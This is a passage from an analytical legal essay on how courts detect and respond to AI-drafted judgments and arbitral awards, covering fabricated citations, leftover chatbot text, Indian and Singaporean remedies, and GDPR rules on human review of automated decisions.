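Suppose, with invented figures, that arbitrators used AI to draft 100 of 1,000 awards. A detector flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the 900 human-written awards, so two-thirds of the 135 flagged awards are AI drafts. Suppose also that the arbitrators carefully reviewed 60 of the 90 flagged AI drafts and thought through every award they wrote themselves. Then only the other 30 flagged AI drafts, or 22% of all flagged awards, would lack real judgment.

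A flag raises the chance that an award was thoughtless from a little over 3% to 22%. That would justify asking the arbitrator for his notes or earlier drafts, but not annulling the award. Even a perfect detector, which would flag all 100 AI drafts and clear every human-written award, would not show which drafts the arbitrators had checked. Stylometry has the same limit, as the Hague judges recognised.

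In some arbitrations the parties know that software wrote the draft. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes a tool that the American Arbitration Association offers for low-value construction disputes decided on documents alone. If the parties agree to use it, the tool assesses the evidence and drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing a binding one. The association expects this to shorten cases from 60–75 days to 30–45. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. A court applying such a law to a tool like this would have to decide when an arbitrator who reviews a software-written draft has delegated the decision.

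The tool also reverses the order of work that made the secretaries' drafts defensible. The arbitrators in *P v Q* said they had formed a view before they saw a draft, whereas this arbitrator can receive a recommended result before forming one. He could read the file and write down a provisional answer before opening the draft. That would use up some of the time the tool saves, but it would leave a record of his own judgment to compare with the final award.

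## Fabricated citations and leftover chatbot text

A detector can only estimate how likely it is that software wrote a passage. Some decision-makers have left clearer evidence by citing cases that do not exist or by forgetting to delete a chatbot's message from the text they signed. Courts in Canada and Argentina have annulled decisions based on such evidence, although a higher court has since reversed one of the Argentine rulings.

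### Five sources that nobody could find

The ARIHQ judgment arose from a dispute over payment for empty rooms at Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults who need daily help, under contract to a public health authority in Montreal. Osman wanted about C$1.2 million for nearly three years in which, by its account, it had places ready and received nothing. The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. Under the agreement that governed the contract, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ did not send one until 1 August 2024.

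The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 on whether the claim was too late, and dismissed the claim a month later. Osman and ARIHQ had argued that Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the three-year limitation period. Jeanniot answered that the 90-day rule was a different kind of deadline, which the parties were free to agree on, and cited five authorities in support.

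The Quebec Superior Court found that none of the five cited sources existed. One was an article by a legal scholar whose name was spelled two ways in the award. Three were court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The fifth was an arbitration award about a hospital, which SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed did not exist. A real decision with a similar number involved a 30-day time limit set by the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited the supposed hospital award for a limit set by contract.

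Santé Québec, the public body that had absorbed the health authority, defended the award by arguing that the use of AI was not on the list of grounds for annulment. Justice Sheehan agreed, but did not think that settled the matter. Santé Québec also argued that without an expert witness he could not find that Jeanniot had used AI, or even that the cited authorities did not exist. Sheehan replied that the challengers only had to show that their account was more likely than not true, and that the reference numbers plainly led elsewhere. Fake citations have a great advantage over evidence about style because a librarian can establish whether a court decision exists, whereas the sentence about Roblox in LaPaglia's case may well have been true.

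Santé Québec also relied on Federal Court rulings that upheld immigration decisions made with Chinook, a government tool that displays applicants' files in a spreadsheet. Sheehan read those rulings differently because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made each decision, and the immigration department said that Chinook contained no AI and no decision-making algorithm.

### From a fake source to a delegated decision

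The five hallucinated sources were the only authorities supporting the award's own legal reasoning. The others appeared where Jeanniot was summarising the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded from this that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

By itself, a fabricated citation proves only that nobody properly checked that source. An arbitrator who cites 20 cases, one of them fake, may have read the other 19. The proof was unusually strong in Jeanniot's case because all five of his citations were false, so he would have discovered the problem by looking up any one of them.

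An AI system very likely invented the citations. People misremember cases, but they seldom make up five sources with convincing titles and reference numbers. But the judgment does not identify a tool or establish what anyone asked it to do.

It is much less clear whether the system decided the case. Jeanniot may have left the hearing convinced that a notice nearly three years old was too late, then asked a chatbot for authorities to support that view. Or he may have uploaded the file and asked who should win. The same award with the same five fakes is about equally likely either way, so discovering the fakes does little to show which happened. The first explanation is at least plausible, because the question was narrow and the hearing was short.

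Sheehan can answer this only by relying on his rule that the chosen arbitrator must write the reasons himself. Under that rule, it hardly matters whether Jeanniot had already made up his mind, because he still had to consider whether the law supported him. His legal argument rested on five nonexistent sources, which shows that he did not. The finding that he failed to review the result is therefore well supported, but the finding that he handed over his authority is well supported only if that authority includes working out the legal justification as well as choosing the winner.

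Commentators describe the ruling in both ways. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman says it concerns the use of AI to effectively decide a case and write the reasons. Dubreuille (2026), in *No Delegation of Judgment*, reads it as limited to cases where AI supplied the legal reasoning behind a decision and the tribunal did not effectively verify it. Dubreuille's reading fits the evidence better.

Sheehan also had to decide whether the fault mattered. He wrote that because the fake authorities were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. He concluded that the fault had probably had an important effect on the result. That is a second leap, from what a party could reasonably think to what probably happened. Earlier in the judgment, Sheehan had cited a genuine 2012 Court of Appeal decision that upheld a contractual duty to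 give notice within 120 days against the same objection under the Civil Code. An arbitrator who had done proper research might have found that case and dismissed the claim anyway, though Sheehan also recorded an argument that another arbitrator had decided the same question the other way.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the judgment as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. It finds "a direct causal nexus" between the fault and the outcome, but this seems too strong. The commentary explains that some courts applying the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, require the objecting party to show that the result would have been different without the fault, and ARIHQ might well have failed that test.

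ARIHQ and Osman also argued at first that Jeanniot had denied them the right to be heard, but they withdrew that argument at the hearing. It might have been easier to prove, because he apparently introduced the five authorities himself, and a party can hardly respond to a precedent that it first sees in the award. The Singapore judges made a similar objection to material from outside the case.

Sheehan limited his ruling, writing that an award does not fail merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool. A court might weigh the fault differently if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. He saw nothing inherently wrong with reliable AI tools and noted that lawyers use them for tasks such as research, summaries and polishing existing text.

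He did not discuss the possibility that an AI system might write an entire award with genuine citations. His rule about who must write the reasons would seem to prohibit such an award. But the losing party would have no fake sources to show the court, and would be in much the same position as Russia in the Yukos case.

### The chatbot's line in a robbery conviction

In November 2023, somebody broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in Argentine Patagonia, and took 2,000 pesos and US$400. Judge Carlos Richeri convicted a man of the robbery in June 2025 and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case depended heavily on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer who studied the footage recognised the defendant, and an expert compared it with photographs of him and his car. Three witnesses said he had been working in another town.

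The defense objected that it had seen no official record of how the police extracted the videos, and that the expert's report was dated later than the scheduled date of his examination. Richeri rejected both objections in section IV of his judgment. A line in Spanish immediately above that section's heading read, in translation, "Here is section IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

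Neither side had raised this. The three appeal judges noticed it while they were checking Richeri's answers to the defense, and in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before another judge. Judge Martín Zacchino considered whether the line might have come from a subordinate, but Richeri had none. The wording was also in the "neutral" Spanish typical of chatbots. (An Argentine would normally write *tenés*, not *tienes*.)

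The province of Chubut allows its judges to use generative AI, but its rules forbid them to delegate decisions to it and require a person to supervise the output before and after using it. Judge Carina Estefanía inferred that Richeri had, at the very least, not supervised the output properly, since he had signed a judgment with the chatbot's message still in it. That inference is sound, because the line was in plain view on the fourth page, so he either did not reread that page or did so very inattentively. But the line is only evidence of how he treated the final text, and he could have thought about the objections before that.

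The judges could not tell what Richeri had asked the chatbot to do, because he had not disclosed that he used AI and nobody had the prompt he had typed. Judge Hernán Dal Verme wrote that it might have been a request to improve the writing or outright delegation, and that "we cannot know" which. Richeri might have written his own answers and used the chatbot roughly as he would an editor, to make the prose clearer, or he might have pasted in the objections and asked for a ruling, in which case the chatbot had done the work of a judge.

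The word "re-edited" helps a little because it implies an earlier version, but the chatbot could have written that version too. The judges thought "without citations" made matters worse, because it suggested that somebody had removed the sources a reader would need to check the argument. Dal Verme also asked whether the chatbot had known about the defendant's earlier convictions for property crimes, which might have biased its answer. Only the full conversation could have settled these questions, but it would not show how carefully Richeri read the replies.

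The appeal judges annulled the conviction because they could not trace the reasoning to Richeri. They did not find that he had delegated the decision, though Estefanía spoke of a probability that he had, and Dal Verme of a concrete risk. In effect, they resolved the uncertainty against the state, which reverses the presumption of regularity. That is easier to defend in a criminal case than in a commercial one, since the state is seeking to imprison someone and the defendant has a right to have a second court examine the reasons.

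Two details in the judgment are better evidence than the missing prompt, and they support opposite conclusions. When the trial ended, Richeri announced his verdict aloud, with written reasons to follow, and said he had considered and rejected the objections to the videos and the expert's report. He may also have used a chatbot before that hearing, but the verdict is some evidence that he had reached his conclusion before anybody pasted section IV into the judgment. The appeal judges checked the record of the verdict only for reasons that could replace the suspect ones, and they found none.

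The other detail is in a footnote to Zacchino's opinion. Section IV described the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", but the prosecution never played the videos at the trial. Richeri had presided over that trial, and the defense was complaining about those same videos. He could have made this mistake without a chatbot, but the statement cannot be right for this case, like the clause from the wrong contract in the Singapore award. It casts more doubt than the chatbot's line does on whether he thought about the objection.

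### Why the province's highest court restored the conviction

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reversed the annulment. In *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the court held that a decision may be annulled only for a substantial breach of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party. Being unable to reconstruct how a judge drafted his ruling did not prove either of these, or that a machine had replaced his judgment. The court sent the case back to different judges on the appeal court to address the objections the defense had actually made.

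This is right as a point about evidence, because not knowing whether Richeri delegated the decision is different from having reason to believe that he did. Appeal judges can also test much of section IV without knowing who wrote it. They can decide whether an expert may date his report five days after his examination, and whether the section is right about the videos.

But the province's highest court said the appeal judges should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who signed them, because deliberation is secret and a judge need not account for the materials he used. If a court must accept this, it is hard to see what evidence could prove outsourcing. In the same opinion, the court insisted that human control over AI must be "real, critical" and come before the ruling. It treated the province's AI rules as binding on judges, but a breach does not by itself invalidate a judgment.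 That leaves enforcement largely to disciplinary proceedings, which the appeal judges had already asked the highest court to consider.

Sheehan drew nearly the opposite lesson from the secrecy of deliberations, reasoning that an arbitrator must keep them secret so that the award reflects only his own opinion. That counts against letting anyone else into the process. In Chubut, the judges used secrecy to stop other courts from asking whether something else had been let in. Both uses are based on judicial independence, but the one in Chubut protects a judge equally whether he has kept his independence or given it away.

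Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, asks why a chatbot's draft should trouble anyone when law clerks have long drafted rulings for judges to sign. Clerks answer to the court, know the file and can be disciplined, but a judge can also sign a clerk's draft without reading it. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes that the test should be whether others can verify that the judge critically examined the draft, not who wrote it. This is a better test than the appeal judges' question about the prompt in Esquel, but it is hard to apply because a signed ruling seldom contains much evidence of such an examination.

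He compares Esquel with a Colombian case in which the judge disclosed his use of ChatGPT, so nobody had to detect it. The judge had to decide whether a boy with autism should be exempt from payments towards his therapy. He ruled for the boy and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers at the end of the ruling. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand, but warned that a decision without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid. The court asked whether the judge had reached his decision before he turned to the chatbot. Under that test, Richeri's spoken verdict would have been the most important evidence in the Esquel case.

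### Other traces and what they reveal

An appeal court in Azul, in the province of Buenos Aires, avoided the difficult step in Sheehan's reasoning. A family court had refused to set the fees of an official curator in a case about a person's legal capacity. According to Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI*, a note by an Argentine law firm, the appeal judges asked the departmental library and then the family court for the scholarship and case law cited in the ruling, and neither could find them. The judges inferred that somebody had misused AI. But they annulled the ruling because the missing sources were essential to its reasoning, so the family court had not given proper legal grounds.

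This is a more secure basis than delegation because the appeal court did not have to find out who had reached the conclusion. A judge who must give legal reasons has failed to do so if her central authorities do not exist, whether she invented them, copied them from a lawyer or got them from a chatbot. Asking the family court for its sources was also fair, because it gave the one office that should have had them a chance to produce them.

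El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that defense lawyers in a Colombian trial for sexual offences found a draft judgment in the electronic case file before the trial had ended. The draft already assessed the evidence, convicted their client and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and it showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to protection of his rights to due process and an impartial trial.

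A fake citation does not show whether the judge decided first and looked for support later. A conviction drafted before closing arguments is much better evidence that someone had settled on an answer without hearing the whole case. The use of AI matters little here, since a draft typed by a clerk would raise the same suspicion. Some judges prepare provisional drafts, and an early draft does not prove that the judge could no longer change his mind, but the defense had good reason to doubt that he would.

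Leftover chatbot text can mean less when the person who left it had no duty to decide the case. In August 2026, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported on a lawyer who left fragments of a chatbot exchange in an appeal. The criminal appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, held that using AI was not a separate ground of nullity and that the consequences depended on whether his arguments were adequate and whether anyone had suffered harm. That is sensible for a lawyer, whose job is to put arguments before a court, but a judge's duty includes weighing them.

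Proof that a judge used AI will also become weaker evidence of neglect as the practice spreads. BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports that the administrative courts of Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings (79%) with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. The judges remain responsible for the final decision. Suppose that judges failed to think through 10% of all the rulings, an invented figure, and that every neglected ruling was AI-assisted, an assumption deliberately unfavourable to AI. Learning that a particular ruling was AI-assisted would then raise the probability of neglect from 10% to only about 13%.

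### When the mistakes become rarer

Estefanía admitted that without the stray line "we would never have discovered" that Richeri had used AI. This is a serious limit on the method. If two judges gave a case the same amount of thought and pasted in the same chatbot text, but one deleted the chatbot's opening line, only the other's ruling would be at risk of annulment. Courts can therefore use leftover text to identify careless users of AI, but it is little help in estimating how many careful-looking judgments nobody thought through.

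Fake citations are somewhat better, because removing them requires a person to look something up. Even so, they depend on the AI system making a mistake. If nobody checks the citations, and the system's errors are independent of one another, the chance that a decision contains at least one fake is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

where *p* is the share of citations that the system invents and *n* is the number of citations in the decision. Take a decision with five citations. If the system invents one in five, an unchecked decision has a 67% chance of containing a fake. If it invents one in 50, the chance falls to about 10%, and at one in 500 it is about 1%. These error rates are invented, but they show how quickly the evidence disappears while the person signing does exactly as little as before.

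Errors are probably not independent. If they were, a system that invented one citation in five would invent every citation in only about one of every 3,000 decisions with five citations. Jeanniot's five fakes suggest that the tool was inventing nearly everything on this topic, as a chatbot may do when it cannot search a legal database. Giving it access to one could remove most of the fakes at once.

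As AI systems invent fewer citations, a fake one remains strong evidence of neglect, because a person who looks up every source will hardly ever sign a document that contains one. But a list with no fakes becomes much weaker evidence that anyone checked it. Suppose nobody checked the citations in 10% of decisions, and people who do check never miss a fake. If the system invents one citation in five, finding that a decision's five citations are all genuine lowers the probability that nobody checked them from 10% to 3.5%. If it invents one in 50, the same finding lowers the probability only to about 9%.

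Counts of known cases do not solve this problem. Giammalva Bonfigli cites a database, kept by Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris, that had recorded more than 850 court cases involving citations fabricated by AI. The figure shows that fabricated citations are widespread, but it is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. If the number of new cases fell, the cause could be more careful lawyers and judges, better software, or opponents who had stopped looking for fakes.

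The errors that remain may also be harder to find. A reader can expose an invented case in a minute by searching for its number, but has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the point for which a judge cites it. The decision about the 30-day limit in the Labour Code shows how close such a mismatch can be. Jeanniot's award gave a reference that did not exist, which made the problem easy to prove. If it had given the correct reference to that real decision, the challengers would have had to argue about what the decision meant, and people also make that kind of mistake without AI.

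Software can also check whether each cited case exists before anyone signs. Courts and arbitrators should probably use it, since nobody should lose a case because of invented law. But an arbitrator could run the check, find no invented cases and still sign an award he had not read. The parties would then lack the kind of evidence that undid Jeanniot's award.

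## What happens after a court finds no independent judgment

Even when courts agree that a decision-maker did not think for himself, they can disagree about what should follow, especially if the decision may have been right anyway. India's Supreme Court annuls any decision that relies on a fake precedent. Singapore's courts ask whether the fault could have affected the decision, and an appeal court can sometimes avoid the question by deciding the case itself.

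### Six false precedents in one order

In 2013 Jammu and Kashmir Bank lent 2 billion rupees to Pan India Utilities, and Essel Infraprojects, a company in the same group, guaranteed the loan. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel over about 874 million rupees. Essel answered that a court-approved restructuring in 2014 had moved its liabilities, including the guarantee, to another company.

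The tribunal rejected that argument in August 2024. In *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2024), Madhu Sinha, writing for its two members, relied on six Supreme Court decisions and attributed a passage to each. Three of the decisions did not exist. Two were real but did not contain the passages attributed to them. The sixth had a wrong reference and an invented passage. In September 2025 an appeal tribunal listed all six in its own decision without noticing the errors and upheld the order.

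Pooja Ramesh Singh, a director of Essel, then went to the Supreme Court of India. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. and Another*, decided on 2 July 2026, the Court set aside both rulings. It declared that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they did not affect the result. The Court said that even "an iota" of such material is enough to invalidate a decision, and compared the material to methyl isocyanate, the gas that, The Wire explains, killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

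A narrower test might well have led to the same order, because every precedent in the tribunal's findings was false in some way, as in the Quebec arbitration. Taken literally, "no decision" would also cast doubt on anything people did under the tribunal's order in the roughly 13 months before the Supreme Court suspended it, an issue the Court did not address.

Less than six months earlier, a High Court judge in Andhra Pradesh had taken nearly the opposite view. A trial judge there had cited four nonexistent rulings when she dismissed objections to a commissioner's report on a disputed property. According to LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied* (2026), Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari let her order stand because she had stated and applied the law correctly. The report was only one piece of evidence, and the objectors could still challenge it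 at trial. The Supreme Court took up the case in February. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), it called reliance on fake rulings "misconduct" and temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the report. The rule it announced in July is incompatible with Tilhari's approach.

### One fake citation among ten sound ones

Suppose the licensing officer who revoked a tavern's licence cites eleven precedents. Ten are genuine and relevant, and a chatbot invented the other. The fake might just repeat a point that two of the genuine cases establish. Or the owner might dispute whether complaints more than a year old count, and the fake might be the officer's only authority for counting them.

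| Approach | The fake repeats a genuine case | The fake is the only authority on a disputed point |
|---|---|---|
| India's zero tolerance | Annul | Annul |
| Singapore's materiality test | Probably uphold | Annul if the owner's answer had a real chance of mattering |
| Fresh decision on appeal | The appeal court decides, probably the same way | The appeal court decides, perhaps differently |

The best argument for the Indian rule is that the legal system depends on people trusting citations. The Supreme Court of India pointed out that judges would struggle to verify every case lawyers cite. Law and Other Things, an Indian law blog, reports that in March 2026 the Court described the circulation of invented judgments as an epidemic. If a fake has no consequences when the result is right, an official in a hurry has little reason to check. Public trust also matters, because an owner who finds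 a made-up case in the decision that closed his tavern is unlikely to be reassured that it made no difference. The rule is also easy to apply, because a court does not have to guess what the officer would have done without the fake.

But much of the harm from annulment falls on the winning side. Jammu and Kashmir Bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of the six precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research, but the bank still lost the order in its favor. A strict rule also gives losing parties, particularly debtors who would benefit from delay, an incentive to search a decision's reasons for a single fake precedent.

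The middle approach comes from *L W Infrastructure v Lim Chin San Contractors*, reported in 2013, which the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted when it considered the copied award. Under this approach, a court considers whether the breach kept something from the arbitrator that might realistically have changed his mind. A "fanciful" chance is not enough, but the challenger does not have to prove that the result would have changed. In the tavern case, the officer did not hear what the owner could have said about the fake precedent, for example that genuine cases point the other way. If the fake only repeats settled law, the owner would have had little to say.

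Letting a decision stand when the error did not affect the outcome protects a winning party who did nothing wrong and avoids the expense of repeating the decision. But judges must speculate about someone else's thinking, and they may be too ready to assume that a result they like was inevitable.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 decisions each contain a fake citation and that a careful second look would change the result in 50. A zero-tolerance rule would require remaking all 1,000 decisions to correct those 50. A materiality test that annulled 200, including 45 of the 50, would correct nearly as many with a fifth of the work. Remaking the other 800 would correct only five more results, so the extra work is justified only if the strict rule prevents enough fake citations in future.

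The third approach, which can be the quickest, is for an appeal court to give the first decision no deference, examine the evidence and reach its own conclusion, as the Singapore High Court did when it upheld Lim Chee Huat's conviction. The parties get a considered decision without a second trial. But the appeal judges may not have heard the witnesses, and the losing side may have little chance to appeal the first real decision it gets. Courts also cannot use this approach where the law or a contract gives the choice to someone else. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained that a court cannot decide the underlying dispute after annulling an award, because the parties chose an arbitrator to do that.

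The materiality test seems the best of the three for a single fake citation, provided courts resolve real doubt in the challenger's favour. Even under that test, courts would rarely uphold a decision like Essel's, in which all six authorities were false.

### The diamond penalty

In October 2025 a customs officer in Surat fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The Gujarat High Court dismissed his appeal in January 2026. Gadiya then told the Supreme Court that several of the judgments and articles in the officer's order were AI-generated.

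In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026), decided on 2 September, the two judges looked up the sources themselves. Justice Dipankar Datta wrote that some of the cases the officer had cited did not exist or had fake citations, and that others existed but did not support the officer's points. The government's lawyer did not contest this. The judges annulled the penalty and the High Court's ruling without considering whether Gadiya had misdescribed the diamonds. They ordered a different officer of the same rank to decide the case again, and left any action against the first officer to the authority that had appointed him or her.

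The misused cases are a problem for the Indian rule. Datta thought they too looked like AI hallucinations, but lawyers and officials also misread real cases without AI. Normally a misreading is an error of law, which a court corrects if it matters. If the same misreading makes a decision void when it comes from AI, a court must again ask who or what wrote the passage.

It is also uncertain whether the rule deters anyone. On 11 August 2026, less than six weeks after the ruling in Singh's case, a customs commissioner in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics. Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* reports that the order cited two Supreme Court judgments that were not in any database. When Quanta asked for copies, the department did not provide them. One order proves little, and the commissioner may not have heard of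 the new rule, but that too would limit its deterrent effect.

### Who should decide again

The customs department agreed to give up its order against Quanta, and the Bombay High Court sent the case back to the Commissioner to decide afresh within eight weeks (Jha, 2026, *AI-Generated Judgments*). Gadiya, by contrast, was entitled to a new officer.

Returning a case to the person who decided it saves time, because she knows the file and may have heard the witnesses. This is reasonable if she made a limited mistake, such as overlooking one document. It is less attractive if she never considered the case properly, because she now has a published result to defend. She also knows which fault the court found and can fix it without reconsidering anything else.

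A new decision-maker has no reputation tied to the first result, but will usually find the old order in the file, so the anchoring that worried the Singapore judges could still occur. Writing down a provisional answer before reading the old reasons would help, as it would with an AI-drafted award. Sometimes nobody else can make the decision. In Australia, only the Minister could use the power to cancel the visas in *Carrascalao*, so a new decision-maker would have required a change of minister.

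A court may also have to decide whether to annul all or only part of a decision. The Singapore Court of Appeal said that the remedy should be proportionate to the harm, so the parties should not have to arbitrate everything again if a breach affects only one separate issue. In an earlier case, *CAJ v CAI*, it had upheld a partial annulment because the arbitrators had relied to some extent on one member's experience of similar disputes, which the parties had no chance to address. Instead of annulling, a court can return the affected issue to the same arbitrators. The contractors in the copied-award case asked for partial annulment as a fallback, but the judges refused because the fault lay in how the arbitrators had prepared the whole award.

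Annulling only part of a decision is riskier for outsourced judgment than for most other faults. If an officer did not think about one issue, that is some evidence that she did not think about the others. A court should uphold the rest only if it has reason to believe that she dealt with it herself, such as corrections she made to a draft. India's "iota" rule seems not to allow this.

### Punishing the author

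Discipline has an advantage over annulment as a deterrent because it falls on the person who failed to check. The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about ordering it. In Singh's case, the Court called a judge's reliance on fake precedents a serious lapse and told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on lawyers who submit them. But the fakes had apparently come from the tribunal, and the Court ordered no action against its members.

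TaxGuru's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Alone Do Not Vitiate Judicial Orders* (2026) reports that the trial judge in Andhra Pradesh told the High Court she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the citations were genuine and regretted not checking them. The High Court accepted her explanation. A month later the Supreme Court called such behaviour misconduct, without distinguishing a first mistake from a habit.

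Punishing every admission gives judges a reason to disclose less. Admissions are valuable because courts seldom get such a direct account of how someone produced a decision. A lighter penalty for a first offence that the judge admits promptly, and a heavier one for concealment or repetition, would preserve most of the deterrent.

### The same result with new reasons

The National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai decided the Essel case again on 24 August 2026, more than seven weeks after a judgment had asked it to do so within two weeks if possible. In *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), two different members of the tribunal again opened insolvency proceedings, accepted the same claim of 874 million rupees and appointed the same insolvency professional. A sceptic could say that two years of litigation had made no practical difference.

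The reasons did change a good deal. In 2024 Sinha had supported her main conclusion with an invented passage about guarantees surviving corporate restructurings. The new members relied instead on two clauses of the guarantee that she had not quoted. Under clause 8, no absorption or merger of Essel would end the guarantee, and under clause 9, it was additional to any other security. The new members also explained that the restructuring had not moved the guarantee, because it transferred the liabilities of one land project and nothing in it identified the guarantee as one of them.

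The new members also answered Essel's other arguments more fully. Essel still argued that a 2017 letter renewing the loan had replaced the old guarantee with one from another company, and that the bank had contradicted itself in that company's insolvency. The members explained why the three precedents Essel cited on replacing or varying a contract did not help it. They found the bank's two positions consistent because a creditor can pursue two guarantors for one debt. Essel lost again, but this time the members cited the clauses that decided the point.

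The sceptic still has a point. The appeal tribunal had already relied on clause 8 in 2025, so the most important improvement in the reasoning was available before the Supreme Court annulled anything. A better text also does not prove that the new members thought harder.

The identical result does not prove a formality either. Suppose that 90% of careful tribunals (an invented figure) would have ruled for the bank, and that a tribunal repeating the old answer would always do so. The same result is then only about 1.1 times as likely from a tribunal that repeated the old answer as from a careful one, which is almost no evidence of a formality.

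In the disputes described earlier, officials often made the same decision again after losing in court. The US Secretary of Agriculture set the same stockyard rates again, the Australian Minister cancelled two visas again within hours of losing, and Chetcuti lost his visa three times. These cases are a biased sample, because someone who gets a favourable second decision has no reason to return to court. A better test would compare how often the result changes when the same person decides again with how often it changes when a new person does. If results hardly ever changed in either group, the original decisions might mostly have been right, or both the original and the new decision-makers might have been deferring to them. Somebody would have to examine the cases to find out which.

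### What a court never sees

An opinion piece in ThePrint argues that alarm about AI citation errors is "wildly disproportionate" because the legal system corrects its own mistakes. Its example is a 1976 ruling that denied people the right to challenge their detention during India's Emergency. The Supreme Court overruled that decision 41 years later, too late to help the people who were detained, so the example is weak support for relying on later correction.

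Correction also depends on somebody challenging the decision. DW notes that the four fake precedents in Andhra Pradesh came to light only on appeal. Even an appeal may not be enough, since Essel's first appeal exposed none of the six fake precedents in its case. Gadiya was fighting a penalty of billions of rupees, and Singh had a senior lawyer. A person with a small claim and no lawyer may never look up the cases cited in the decision against them.

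The chance that a fake citation leads to annulment is roughly

*chance of a challenge × chance that someone then notices the fake × chance that the court then annuls*

Suppose that losing parties challenge 10% of decisions containing a fake citation, that someone notices the fake in half of those, and that a lenient court annuls 40% of the decisions in which it learns of one. A decision containing a fake then has a 2% chance of being annulled. A zero-tolerance rule, under which the court annuls every decision in which it learns of a fake, would raise that chance to 5%. Keeping the lenient rule but automatically checking every citation on appeal would raise it to 4%, and combining zero tolerance with automatic checks would raise it to 10%. In this example, at least 90% of fakes go uncorrected whatever the courts do, because nobody challenges the decisions that contain them.

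Even a successful challenge may come after the harm. The 2024 order suspended Essel's board. The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Board of India's *Essel Infraprojects Limited* lists a Supreme Court order halting the matter on 22 September 2025, almost 13 months later. The bank then waited another 11 months for the tribunal to reach the same result.

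## What the law requires of people who review automated decisions

Banks, employers and online platforms use software to refuse loans, reject job applicants or dismiss drivers, and they make many more decisions than ministers and arbitrators do. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid the rule by having a person take part in the decision. It therefore has a reason to appoint a reviewer whether or not she does anything, and courts and regulators have to work out whether she made the decision or only approved it.

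*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection agency (AEPD), cites guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, a decision is solely automated when no human takes part in the decision process. Regulators have not read this definition literally. A literal reading would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click a button. The AEPD recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

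Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view in 2019, while Article 22 still applied there in its original form. It said reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

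As with the Utah search warrants, a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove carelessness. The ICO did not treat agreement alone as a failure, but it expected an organisation whose reviewers usually agreed with the automated decisions to have other evidence that they were thinking about them.

### When a credit score decides the loan

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will meet payment commitments, and banks use the score when they consider loan applications. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, or whether only the bank made a decision.

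The judges held that the agency makes an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the agency's score when deciding whether to deal with the applicant. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, they noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation. The agency could then say it had only calculated a score, and the bank could say one of its staff had made the decision.

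The ruling was about how much the score influenced the bank's decision, not whether bank staff thought about the application. A loan officer might read every application carefully and still refuse everyone with a low score because she trusts the statistics more than her own impression. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the score could still have determined the outcome, much as a rigid policy can determine the outcome of a licensing case even when the officer has read the whole file.

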